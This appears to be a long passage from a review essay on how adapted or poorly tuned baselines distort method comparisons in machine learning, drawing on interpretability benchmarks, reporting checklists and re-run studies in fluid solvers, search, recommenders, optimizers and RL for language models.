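In the second track, a researcher proposes that certain features of an activation hold a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The test runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the values of those features with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer, except on IOI, where it measures the error in predicted preferences.

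An entry consists of a function that turns an activation into features, its inverse, and a rule for choosing the tokens. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its own directions in activation space using the known variable. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select the useful neurons and SAE features.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons with mask | SAE features with mask | Whole activation |
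|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carried 1 in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS was the only method that learned its features from the variable itself, so its lead is unsurprising. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is more informative because the same kind of mask selected both. Neurons averaged higher than SAE features in all 16 combinations of task, variable and model where both were tested. A badly chosen feature, the suspected problem in AxBench, is unlikely to explain this gap, because the mask was trained on labelled examples and could select many features at once.

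No method convincingly found the carried 1. DAS seemed to find it in Llama when tested on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether there was a carry, but it had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in those prompts. DAS failed completely when Mueller and colleagues used random second prompts, so anyone who had tested only the first kind of prompt could easily have mistakenly reported a discovery.

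### What the interface does to its entrants

Any interface suits some methods better than others, so many entrants have to be adapted. For example, the concept track requires a function with an exact inverse, but an SAE can't reconstruct an activation exactly. Mueller and colleagues therefore add the SAE's reconstruction error for the original prompt back in after each swap. If that error contains some of the information about a city's country, information about the old country stays in the activation and can make the swap fail. This is mostly a weakness of the SAE itself, because a user would have to deal with the same error. But the score measures the features and the error together, so it is a weaker measure of how well the features alone represent a country.

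Information flow routes needed a larger change. Mueller and colleagues rewrote the method to score connections, but the scores for the connections entering any one component always add up to 1, so they can't be used to rank connections across the whole network. The researchers had to build the method's circuits with a step-by-step search from the output instead. The converted method did worse on CMD than random scores in 3 of 11 combinations of task and model, but this is weak evidence against the original method because they tested a conversion of it.

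The harness also favours methods that replace activations in the same way as its test. On GPT-2 and IOI, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with average activations and 0.30 with "optimal" values learned by training. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses counterfactual activations. They also simplified the version with learned values. To save compute, they learned the values separately from the circuit, while the method's inventors learn both together.

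Limited compute probably hurt exact patching as well. Exact patching directly measures what attribution patching estimates, yet its CMD on Qwen and IOI was worse, at 0.49 against 0.15. This may be because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples to save time, or because it measures one connection at a time and can miss how connections work together. They also left out any run that would have taken more than a week. The slowness is a real constraint for users with similar computers, but the poor score may understate how well exact patching would perform for a laboratory with far more compute.

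The tuning rule also allows handicaps. Entrants can use the validation data as much as they like, so some methods may be tuned more thoroughly than others. For their own runs, Mueller and colleagues tried six values of one setting for uniform gradient sampling. In the concept track, they did no exhaustive searches and used one learning rate for all tasks except IOI. The comparisons of LoRA variants showed how misleading a single learning rate can be, so small differences between the methods in this track deserve little weight.

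MIB also counts a component as equivalent to all of its outgoing connections, which makes the circuits found by node methods look large. Mueller and colleagues write that node methods do poorly on both scores, but their CPR results contain exceptions. On the colour questions with Llama, node attribution with integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.87, against 1.05 for the version that scores connections. Its CMD was worse, at 0.33 against 0.14 (lower is better). Both scores are legitimate, but CPR rewards finding the components that help with the task, while CMD rewards matching the model, including the parts that hurt.

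Some methods don't fit such an interface at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that some circuits consist of features from a replacement model, a second network trained to imitate parts of the original model. Researchers must check that the imitation is accurate before interpreting such a circuit, a step they can skip for circuits made of the original model's own components.

### Rankings in other harnesses

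*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven types with one library and scored them on eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, came fifth of seven on the usual test, reconstruction at a given number of active features, when fewer than 100 features were active. But they did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of about 40 to 200 active features. The standard SAE came last on reconstruction but did best at detecting a concept with a single feature, though only with more than 200 active features. A comparison restricted to the usual range would have handicapped it on that metric.

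A shared harness can still have poor metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. Both test whether removing a few features removes one concept and leaves others alone. At one common setting, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse. Matryoshka SAEs had come first on five metrics, including these two, so that result is less impressive than it looked.

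Noise in the metrics can produce a spurious winner even in a fair comparison, especially when the SAEs are similar. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 metrics clearly separated the variants. On nine metrics, each of the three training runs had a different winner. Re-running the evaluation on one fixed SAE also changed the score. For one of the two rejected metrics, at one setting, two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable, and the average score was only 0.094.

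AObench, the test suite for Activation Oracles, has a different weakness, because the people who built it also entered the winning method. Bauer and colleagues report that their new recipe raised the overall score, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. They retrained the original recipe with the same budget of 50 million tokens, which is fair between the two, although the original oracle had trained on about 65 million. However, the new recipe's training data comes from the target model's own reasoning, which is also the subject of many AObench tasks, while the original recipe used mostly web text and questions about prompts. Some of the gain may therefore come from the closer match between the suite and the new training data. The team did include two tests from the original oracle paper.

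*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) brought together nine machine unlearning methods and three benchmarks that had been hard to compare. RMU had existed only for the benchmark on hazardous knowledge, and NPO had different formulas on the other two. In a comparison of eight of the methods under ten metrics, SimNPO, a method related to NPO, ranked first. Dorna and colleagues warn about the ranking's limitations, and it doesn't replace a comparison at matched retention.

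They also tested the metrics by training 30 models on the texts to forget and 30 on similar data without that information, then checking how well each metric separated the two groups. ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference, had an AUC of only 0.79. A method that scores well on ROUGE may therefore have removed less knowledge than its score suggests.

HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) standardises tests of attacks that try to make a language model produce harmful answers. It sets the same limit for everyone on how many tokens the model may write before a judge rates the answer, because changing this overlooked setting could move an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

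Standard testing also had a large effect for image classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning, on more than 50 published defences. In all but one case they measured lower robustness than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its public ranking.

### When the scoring rule picks the winner

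Deletion is a common test for explanations of image classifiers. It replaces pixels in order of importance, as ranked by the explanation, and measures how quickly the classifier's score falls. The experimenter must choose the replacement, such as black, noise or a blur. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this choice changes which attribution method scores best. In that paper, "baseline" means the replacement image, not a baseline method.

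Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the Deletion ranking changed considerably depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. The replacement matters even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the output three times as much for the first pixel. They proved that for linear models, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients are among the best possible methods when the replacement is zero. With uniform noise, the best methods are Saliency and SmoothGrad, which rely on the gradient alone.

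A related test, Insertion, starts from an image with all its pixels replaced and restores the most important ones first. Its rankings were much more stable, but about 80% of the Insertion score came from images very unlike anything the classifier had seen in training. The test may therefore mostly reward explanations that quickly make the image look normal again. No existing replacement that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Their own replacement, which they optimise for each classifier, improves the trade-off.

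The tests of LRP on transformers also removed or replaced parts of the input, so their results could depend on the choice of replacement. An experimenter could, deliberately or by accident, choose one that favors a new method.

Circuit tests have a similar weakness. When a test replaces everything outside a circuit, the components inside it receive unfamiliar inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked how often this makes the faithfulness score prefer the worse of two circuits. Their main experiment had four steps:

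1. They started from circuits that earlier researchers had described, and swapped between one component and 75% of the components for others from outside the circuit. All the circuits for a task stayed the same size.
2. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's.
3. On 100 other prompts, they measured how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, usually as the share of answers that matched. This check always replaced outside activations with ones from other prompts.
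4. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the check.

| Pairs compared, on four tasks in pretrained models | Replacement used for the faithfulness score | Misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edited circuits | Activations from other prompts | 4.4% to 7.8%, depending on the task |
| Edited circuits, Greater-Than only | Zeros | 53.4% |
| Circuits found by ACDC and three other methods | Activations from other prompts | 13.2% to 24.4%, depending on the method |

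Random choice would misrank about half the pairs, so the faithfulness score is usually right when the replacement activations come from other prompts. Many of the errors are small. Among the edited circuits, the higher-ranked circuit in a misranked pair was worse by between 1.2 and 4.0 percentage points on average, and some of that difference could be noise because there were only 100 test prompts. But 333 pairs had a difference of at least 5 points. When the replacement activations were zeros on Greater-Than, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by 25.5 points on average.

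The check also replaces everything outside the circuit, so it isn't a neutral measure of the true circuit either. It uses the same kind of replacement as the first and third rows of the table, so the high rate for zeros partly reflects a disagreement between two kinds of intervention. Geng and colleagues have better evidence that the replacements cause errors. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 misrankings reversed, although they had chosen those 100 from the persistent cases. MIB uses activations from other prompts, so the lower rates are more relevant to it, but even these are high enough that a CMD difference of 0.01 or 0.02 shouldn't decide which of two circuit finders is better.

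The code used to score a benchmark can change a model's result. Hugging Face explained in 2023 why its leaderboard gave Llama-65B a much lower score than expected on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. One implementation gave the model 63.7% and another gave it 48.8%. The first checked which answer letter the model produced, while the second compared the probabilities of the full answers. Similarly, in MIB's results, Llama-3.1 8B got 71% of the IOI examples right when the correct name had to be its top choice among all tokens, and 100% when the harness compared only the two names.

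### Three ways to make entries fairer

Letting inventors submit their own methods is the best protection against bad conversions, because they know which changes do the least damage. MIB accepts outside submissions on both tracks, and its private test set makes it harder to tune a submission to the test questions. But old methods may have nobody left to submit them, and inventors can report their results selectively. Harness designers need to forbid or separately list submissions scored only on selected concepts, like the filtered SAE in AxBench.

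Running each task under several conditions, such as several token counts for an Activation Oracle, helps more when the dispute is about inputs. Karvonen and colleagues similarly recommend training new SAEs at several levels of sparsity, with comparable baselines at each. Explanation tests could use several replacement images. This multiplies the work, and each method still needs at least one condition that suits it. IFR would need a different interface, since more tasks of the same kind wouldn't fix its conversion.

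Neither remedy shows how hard entrants searched for good settings. Entrants would have to publish a log of every configuration they tried and its validation score. If the search was random, readers could use the formula from *Show Your Work* to compare two methods at the same number of trials. They could also check whether the best setting was at the edge of the range searched. The entry requirements that Mueller and colleagues describe include circuits, scores and code, but no such log. Adding one would require no extra runs, because entrants have to search anyway.

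## What papers are asked to report about their baselines

Most comparisons still don't use a shared harness, so readers rely on each paper's account of how the baselines were run. Conferences and journals have rules for reporting experiments that go into some detail but rarely mention baselines.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to answer a 16-question checklist and publishes the answers with the paper. ICML, a similar conference, had its own list of questions in its 2024 guidelines. Authors who submit to the main conferences on language processing complete ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) judges papers on the two questions in its *Acceptance Criteria*. *REFORMS* (2023) is a proposed 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning in their own fields.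 Princeton University hosts a version online.

| Rules | Closest wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2026 | "hyperparameters, how they were chosen" | Tuning in general, with no mention of baselines |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | "the new proposed method and baselines" | Scripts that reproduce the results of both |
| ICML, 2024 | "data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen" | Tuning in general |
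| ACL Rolling Review | "hyperparameter search and best-found hyperparameter values" | Tuning in general |
| ACL Rolling Review | "If you modified an existing library, explain what changes you made" | Changes to software packages, such as those for scoring |
| TMLR | "supported by accurate and convincing evidence" | All claims, with no list of what to report |
| Princeton University's copy of REFORMS | "model comparisons are against appropriate baselines" | The choice of baseline, which authors must justify |

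The NeurIPS guidance on scripts comes closest to covering adaptations. A script shows what the authors ran, so a determined reader could discover that a baseline received one activation instead of fifty. The script needn't show why, or how many settings the authors tried first. Authors can also decline to share code if they give a reason. They are also asked to report the compute behind each run and an estimated total, but they can answer fully without dividing the total between their own method and the baselines.

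ACL Rolling Review also asks whether authors used existing code, data and models in a way "consistent with their intended use". The guidance explains intended use in terms of access conditions and safety, so most authors will think of licences when they answer, even though the literal wording would also cover any baseline used outside the setting it was designed for.

REFORMS has the most useful wording on tuning. For every model "reported in the paper", it asks for the range of hyperparameters, a justification for that range, and the selection method. Those models presumably include baselines in the results table. But REFORMS doesn't ask for the number of trials, and it was written for applied science, not for papers that propose a new interpretability method.

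Reviewers get little extra guidance on baselines. In its 2026 instructions, NeurIPS asks them in general terms whether the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims. It is more specific about papers written for a particular real-world use, which should compare a new method with both "baseline ML methods" and common approaches from outside machine learning. For proposed competitions, NeurIPS asks reviewers more directly, "Are baselines available and credible?"

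### What authors report in practice

Before the language-processing conferences introduced their checklist, Dodge and colleagues checked what 50 papers from a 2018 conference had reported. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, 14% described how the values were searched for, and 8% gave the ranges searched. A reader could usually copy the winning configuration but couldn't tell how much effort had gone into finding it.

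Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors answered "Yes" to 62.7% of the questions. Most claimed to report search ranges, and somewhat under half claimed to report the number of trials. These rates are much higher than those for 2018, but the 2018 rates came from a check by hand and these come from authors' own answers. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of authors said their code was available, but reviewers put the figure at 27.7%. The 664 submissions with "Yes" to every question had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average, and some of their authors had probably just clicked through the form. Answers hardly changed over the four conferences, so any improvement seems to have come at the start.

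An author could truthfully answer "Yes" to the item "Number of hyperparameter search trials" after reporting that number only for the new method, so readers learn little about the baselines from a "Yes". The item on running time, by contrast, specified the average "for each approach". Adding those three words to the tuning items would have extended them to baselines.

Another 22% of submissions had "not applicable" for every hyperparameter question. Some of these authors had trained no models, while others had reused settings from earlier work. Copied settings need reporting as much as tuned ones do. In the DPO experiments, a setting copied from one data set to another was sometimes the worst of the nine compared.

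Varoquaux asked authors about baselines directly in *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020*. Most of those with experiments said they had also optimised their baselines, typically about four of them. Almost half of those who tuned did it by hand, and they usually trained fewer than 50 models. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, however, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on evaluation problems and concluded that researchers often tune baselines less carefully than their own methods.

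Both could be right, because an author who gives the new method 50 trials and the baseline three has still optimised both methods. The response rates were also only 35.6% for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR, and careful experimenters may have been more willing to reply.

None of this evidence shows how often authors report search ranges for baselines specifically. The closest evidence is the review of papers on LoRA variants, most of which presented results under a fixed learning rate.

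### One method and a few good examples

In genomics, many papers that use interpretability methods don't include a comparison. The position paper *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) surveyed 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. A language model extracted the details from each paper. One of the researchers checked the output for 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of it.

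Of the papers, 86% used a single interpretability method without comparing it with others or giving a reason for the choice. Nearly half judged the explanations by whether they looked plausible, and 2.81% tested them in laboratory experiments. Most presented one to three cases where the explanation matched known biology, usually without saying how many other cases were examined.

The 86% may be somewhat too high for interpretability research, because the search terms included "attention mechanism", which also picks up papers that use attention as an ordinary part of a network. Many of the other papers are probably applied work whose authors wanted to explain one result, not to rank methods. Still, their readers can't tell whether another method would have given a different explanation.

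Zhou and colleagues ran five attribution methods on three DNA models that predict where certain proteins bind. Averaged over models and proteins, the highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, and one pair had −0.021. Every method found the binding site reasonably well for one protein whose site is long and distinctive. For two other proteins, nearly all the explanations missed the binding site, although a few convincing examples were still easy to find.

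Zhou and colleagues' own experiment also contains an adapted baseline. The Categorical Jacobian measures how strongly each pair of positions in a DNA sequence depends on each other, while the other four methods score single positions. To compare all five, Zhou and colleagues averaged each position's dependencies over all its partners. They report this change and the reason for it, which many papers don't do. On a protein with a binding site of about six letters, the adapted method had the lowest score of the five. The method itself could be weak, or the averaging could have diluted strong links between a few neighbouring letters. Scoring each position by its strongest link instead would help distinguish between these explanations.

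### A record for one adapted baseline

A short record could supply what the checklists leave out. Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, already expect authors to list the hyperparameters they searched for each model, with the ranges, the number of trials and the final settings. Authors who adapt a baseline should also report what they changed and how that affected its score.

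In an invented example, a team proposes a detector for deceptive answers and compares it with an older detector that averages the activations of all the tokens in an answer. The new detector has an AUC of 0.86, and the older one, as the team ran it, has 0.74.

| Field | Entry for the older detector |
|---|---|
| Native setting | Activations of all tokens in the answer; a 7-billion-parameter chat model; 10,000 labelled answers |
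| First change, with reason | Last token only, because the team had saved no other activations |
| Second change, with reason | 2,000 labelled answers, because no more exist for this task; the new detector has the same limit |
| Native result | Published AUC 0.91; the team's code gets 0.90 on the original data |
| Search for the baseline | 4 layers and 3 learning rates, 12 trials; the best layer was the deepest one tried |
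| Search for the new method | 12 layers and 5 learning rates, 60 trials |
| Inputs | Baseline: one activation. New method: one activation and the user's question |
| Contact with the inventors | They replied, and advised using all tokens and trying deeper layers |
| Run with all tokens restored, 12 trials | 0.82 |
| Run with the last token only, 60 trials | 0.75 |

The two extra runs test the causes separately. Restoring the tokens closes 67% of the gap, (0.82 − 0.74) / (0.86 − 0.74), and the larger search closes 8%. The native result makes a programming error unlikely. The shortage of labelled answers is a real constraint, so it isn't a handicap, even if it hurts the older detector more.

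The fairer comparison is 0.86 against 0.82, because anyone who can save one activation can save them all. Some of the remaining lead may come from the user's question, which only the new detector receives, and another run could test that. The team can keep the 0.74 in the paper as a result about single activations.

Sometimes the authors can't undo the change because the original method can't run on the new network. They can then make the same change in the method's original setting and report the effect. If the older detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.81 on its original data when it read only the last token, readers would have a rough idea of how much the change hurts performance, though the drop may be different in the new setting.

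Contacting a method's inventors can prevent mistakes. An email, for example, might have cleared up Jørgensen and Hansen's apparent misreading of how AxBench chose its steering strengths. But inventors want their method to do well and may recommend settings they found by looking at test results, so the team should still use validation data to choose among their suggestions.

Researchers already publish parts of such a record. The UAV team reported its own error in the LatentQA code, the AVPO team described its Patchscopes run as an adaptation, and the AxBench team warned that its feature labels might be poor. These disclosures let readers judge the comparisons.

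### Cost, space and readers

Most of the fields describe work the authors have already done. Only the native result and the extra runs need compute, and often not much. For example, running the oracle with more tokens would probably have added little to the AVPO project's total compute. Reproducing the native result for a very large model may take too much compute, and in that case "not attempted" is an honest and useful entry. Authors could also limit the full record to the baseline their main claim depends on.

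NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both accept supporting evidence in an appendix, so page limits are a weak reason not to report baseline details. Lack of time before the deadline is a bigger constraint. Magnusson and colleagues suggest letting authors submit checklists, code and appendices of any length a week after the paper.

Reviewers may cause some of the poor adaptations. TMLR notes that a gap between claims and evidence often leads reviewers to ask for more experiments. If a reviewer asks for a method that doesn't fit the setting, the authors have to adapt it quickly. They have little reason to do it well, because a low baseline score satisfies the reviewer and a high one could get the paper rejected. This explanation is plausible but not established, since nobody seems to have counted how many adapted baselines enter papers this way.

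TMLR also lets authors narrow a claim instead of running another experiment. A team whose detector works without access to activations could claim an advantage only for users who lack that access, and leave out a meaningless score for an activation classifier. At NeurIPS, a team could explain the omission under limitations, where the organisers tell reviewers not to penalise honesty, though reviewers may not follow that instruction.

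The most serious objection is that nobody will read the record. The evidence on checklists is mixed. At two conferences in 2021, 17.0% of reviewers called the authors' answers very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful. At NeurIPS in 2019, only 34% found them useful, though reviewers in that survey could also answer that they hadn't read them. In those years the language-processing conferences didn't publish the answers. Magnusson and colleagues wrote that ACL 2023, one of the largest of these conferences, would publish them. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and later conferences in the same family must include the completed checklist, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

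A record can be worth writing even if few people read it, because one of them may re-run the comparison. When Dodge and colleagues re-examined the SciTail results, they had to guess the search ranges because the original paper didn't give them. But a record in an appendix won't help people who read only the abstract and the main table, so the score from the run that undoes the change should go in the main table, next to the original score.

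### Agreeing on the comparison beforehand

Authors report these details about their baselines after they know which method won. In a preregistered comparison, they write down the baselines, inputs, search ranges and scoring rule before they run anything. They can't then stop tuning a baseline once it has fallen behind, or switch to a measure that suits their own method. Reviewers who see the plan can also object to a bad adaptation while it is still easy to fix. A NeurIPS workshop tried this in 2020, with reviewers judging proposals before the experiments were run.

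Preregistration doesn't improve a bad plan that nobody questions. The team in the invented case would have got the same 0.74 if it had preregistered the last-token version. Preregistration also suits the final comparison better than the development of a method, which involves too much trial and error to plan in advance.

Authors also need somewhere to publish if the new method loses. TMLR tells reviewers not to reject a paper for failing to set a new record, and it accepts reproducibility studies with lessons that go beyond the original paper. NeurIPS has a category for negative results but requires them to be surprising. A finding that a well-tuned old method matches a new one might not qualify, because it has happened so often.

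In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test together and agree in advance on what would count against each side. This deals with bad adaptations more directly, because each method has someone who wants it to run well. The work on Activation Oracles came fairly close, though it wasn't a formal adversarial collaboration. Bauer and colleagues' team included the lead author of the original oracle paper and Nanda, a co-author of the post criticising oracles. The team accepted some of the post's complaints and disputed another. But it was also developing a better oracle, so nobody on it had a strong interest in a rival method such as AVPO. A joint test of oracles and AVPO would need both teams to agree on the number of tokens, the judge and the questions before either saw a score.

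## How much of a reported advantage disappears when comparisons are re-run

The effect of better reporting and joint tests would depend on how much of a typical reported advantage comes from weak or weakened baselines. The most systematic evidence is from other parts of machine learning, where researchers have selected papers by a fixed rule and checked or re-run their comparisons.

### Solvers for the equations of fluids

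Engineers predict how air and water flow by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as velocity vary over space and time. Standard solvers usually divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce an answer faster.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) tried to find every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. The search covered the publications of known researchers in the field and everything that cited either of two key papers. Of the 358 articles shortlisted, 82 qualified, and 76 of those claimed to beat the standard solver.

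They then checked each of the 76 against two rules:

1. The paper must compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
2. The standard solver must be an efficient one for that equation.

A typical violation of the first rule is to time the network against the very accurate solver that produced its training data. This handicaps the solver by running it more accurately than the comparison requires. On a coarser grid, it might match the network's accuracy in a fraction of the time. Violations of the second rule usually involve choosing a weak baseline.

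Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. Twenty-five broke the second, and the other 35 broke only the first. McGreivy and Hakim emailed every paper's authors to let them point out mistakes, and changed six entries in response.

They also re-ran ten of the comparisons with a stronger solver, mostly from highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. These are six of the results:

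| Network and problem | Reported result | Result against the stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, one-dimensional transport | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned corrections to a coarse grid, two-dimensional flow | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Learned discretisation, Burgers' equation | 4 to 8 times fewer values to compute | 2 to 4 times fewer |
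| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Network for Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The stronger solver beat the network in seven of the ten comparisons. Speed-ups multiply, so it is natural to calculate the share of the gap closed with logarithms. The Fourier neural operator's speed-up fell from 1,000 times to 7 times, which closes 72% of the gap (1 − log 7 / log 1,000) but leaves the network faster. That re-run favored the network, which ran on a graphics processor while the solver ran on a laptop's CPU.

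### Recommender systems and text retrieval

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 papers from four conference series between 2015 and 2018 that used neural networks to recommend a list of items. They could reproduce only seven. They then tested simple older methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, on the same data and tried 35 configurations of each. Six of the seven networks failed to beat these methods consistently. The seventh beat them, but it did not beat a well-tuned linear method.

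One of the six methods had beaten every baseline in its original paper, which didn't describe how those baselines were tuned. The paper hadn't included the baseline of recommending the most popular items to everyone. On one of the paper's data sets, this baseline put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the method's neural network.

The extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 26 papers. Only 12 were reproducible, and simple methods could outperform 11 of those. The one exception was clearly better than the older methods on only one data set. The networks kept the settings their inventors had published for the same data, so the re-runs didn't obviously handicap them. But both studies tuned old baselines and added missing ones at the same time,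 so the totals don't show how much of the reported advantage came from poorly tuned baselines and how much from leaving out stronger ones.

In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Lin took two then-recent papers on neural networks for search and tuned older methods on the same document collection, with the same data splits. The scores are average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the results.

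In the first paper, the new model scored 0.2971 and the best older method scored 0.2865. The older method was query expansion, which adds words from the first results to the query and searches again. Lin's version of query expansion scored 0.2973, which closes 102% of the gap, though Lin had changed the underlying ranking formula as well as tuning the method. On another measure, the share of the first 20 documents that are relevant, the same re-run closed only 56% of the gap.

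In the second paper, the new model scored 0.272 and BM25, a standard keyword formula, scored 0.238. Tuning BM25 raised its score to 0.253, so weak tuning accounts for 44% of the new model's lead. Query expansion, a baseline the paper had left out, beat the new model with a score of 0.299.

Lin picked the two papers as examples and didn't generalise from them. A follow-up, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), collected 109 papers that used the same document collection. In 33% of them, the baseline was worse than the median entry in a 2004 competition on that collection. The follow-up also added five neural models to the tuned query expansion, and only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. DRMM gained 0.012 to 0.014, roughly half the 0.024 its inventors had reported over a weaker baseline. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), another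 team later found the same pattern with different code and more models.

In *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), a year after the original article, Lin took back the earlier scepticism about neural search because the field had progressed so much since then. The old comparisons were still weak, but they were a poor guide to what the next neural models could do.

### Optimizers

AdamW is the standard optimizer for training language models, and papers on newer optimizers often claim to train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this speed-up comes from unequal tuning. For each of 11 optimizers, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until no change did. They measured speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss,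 divided by the amount the other optimizer needed.

Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most of the speed-ups claimed for other optimizers. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. When a claimed speed-up falls from 2 times to 1.4 times, 51% of the advantage disappears, measured on a logarithmic scale.

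At 1.2 billion parameters, the best speed-up over AdamW was only about 1.1x. AdamW was well tuned at both sizes, so this further drop reflects a limit on how far the small-scale result extends rather than a handicapped baseline.

The developers of the optimizer Soap had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed 1.4-fold advantage was among the closest to the re-run result. Sophia's developers had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but the code they used for both optimizers didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models under half a billion parameters.

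Re-runs can also disagree with each other. Semenov and co-workers found that two variants of AdamW beat the optimizer Muon, but Wen and colleagues tested one of those variants and found that Muon beat it. Wen and colleagues think the main reason for the disagreement is that Semenov's team used much smaller batches.

Some advantages remain when comparisons are re-run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) adopts the same baseline setting and reports that a new version of Muon is 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and that its lead grows in longer runs. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared optimizers on four tasks after tuning them with equal care. No optimizer beat AdamW on two tasks, and three beat it by a tiny margin on the third. On the fourth, a language task, Muon and a related method had a substantial lead, although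 those runs were shorter than the full training budget.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

Papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning usually report how much a model's score rises during training. The baseline is the same model before training, and a poor prompt or a strict answer checker can handicap it.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, checked seven popular papers against official or standardised scores for the models before RL training. Most of the papers reported pre-RL scores that were too low, and in several the RL-trained model did worse than the original model did when measured properly.

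One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards*, which found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points. The paper reported a score of about 49% before this training, but a standardised test gave 64.3%. Starting from the higher score would remove 71% of the gain if the score after training stayed the same.

We don't know whether the trained models' scores would stay the same, because Chandak and colleagues hadn't re-run those models. As far as they knew, the papers had not released them. A commenter on their post pointed out that a better test might raise the scores before and after training by the same amount, which would leave the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing every model in the same way would be ideal. The commenter thought the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, which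 is a weaker criticism than saying the conclusions were wrong.

The *Spurious Rewards* team later found that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt improved the untrained model by 19.4% (*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*). This makes it more plausible that much of the 21.4-point gain reported in *Spurious Rewards* came from how the model was prompted. The paper's ICML 2026 version still reports that gain and explains it partly by training that strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning in code.

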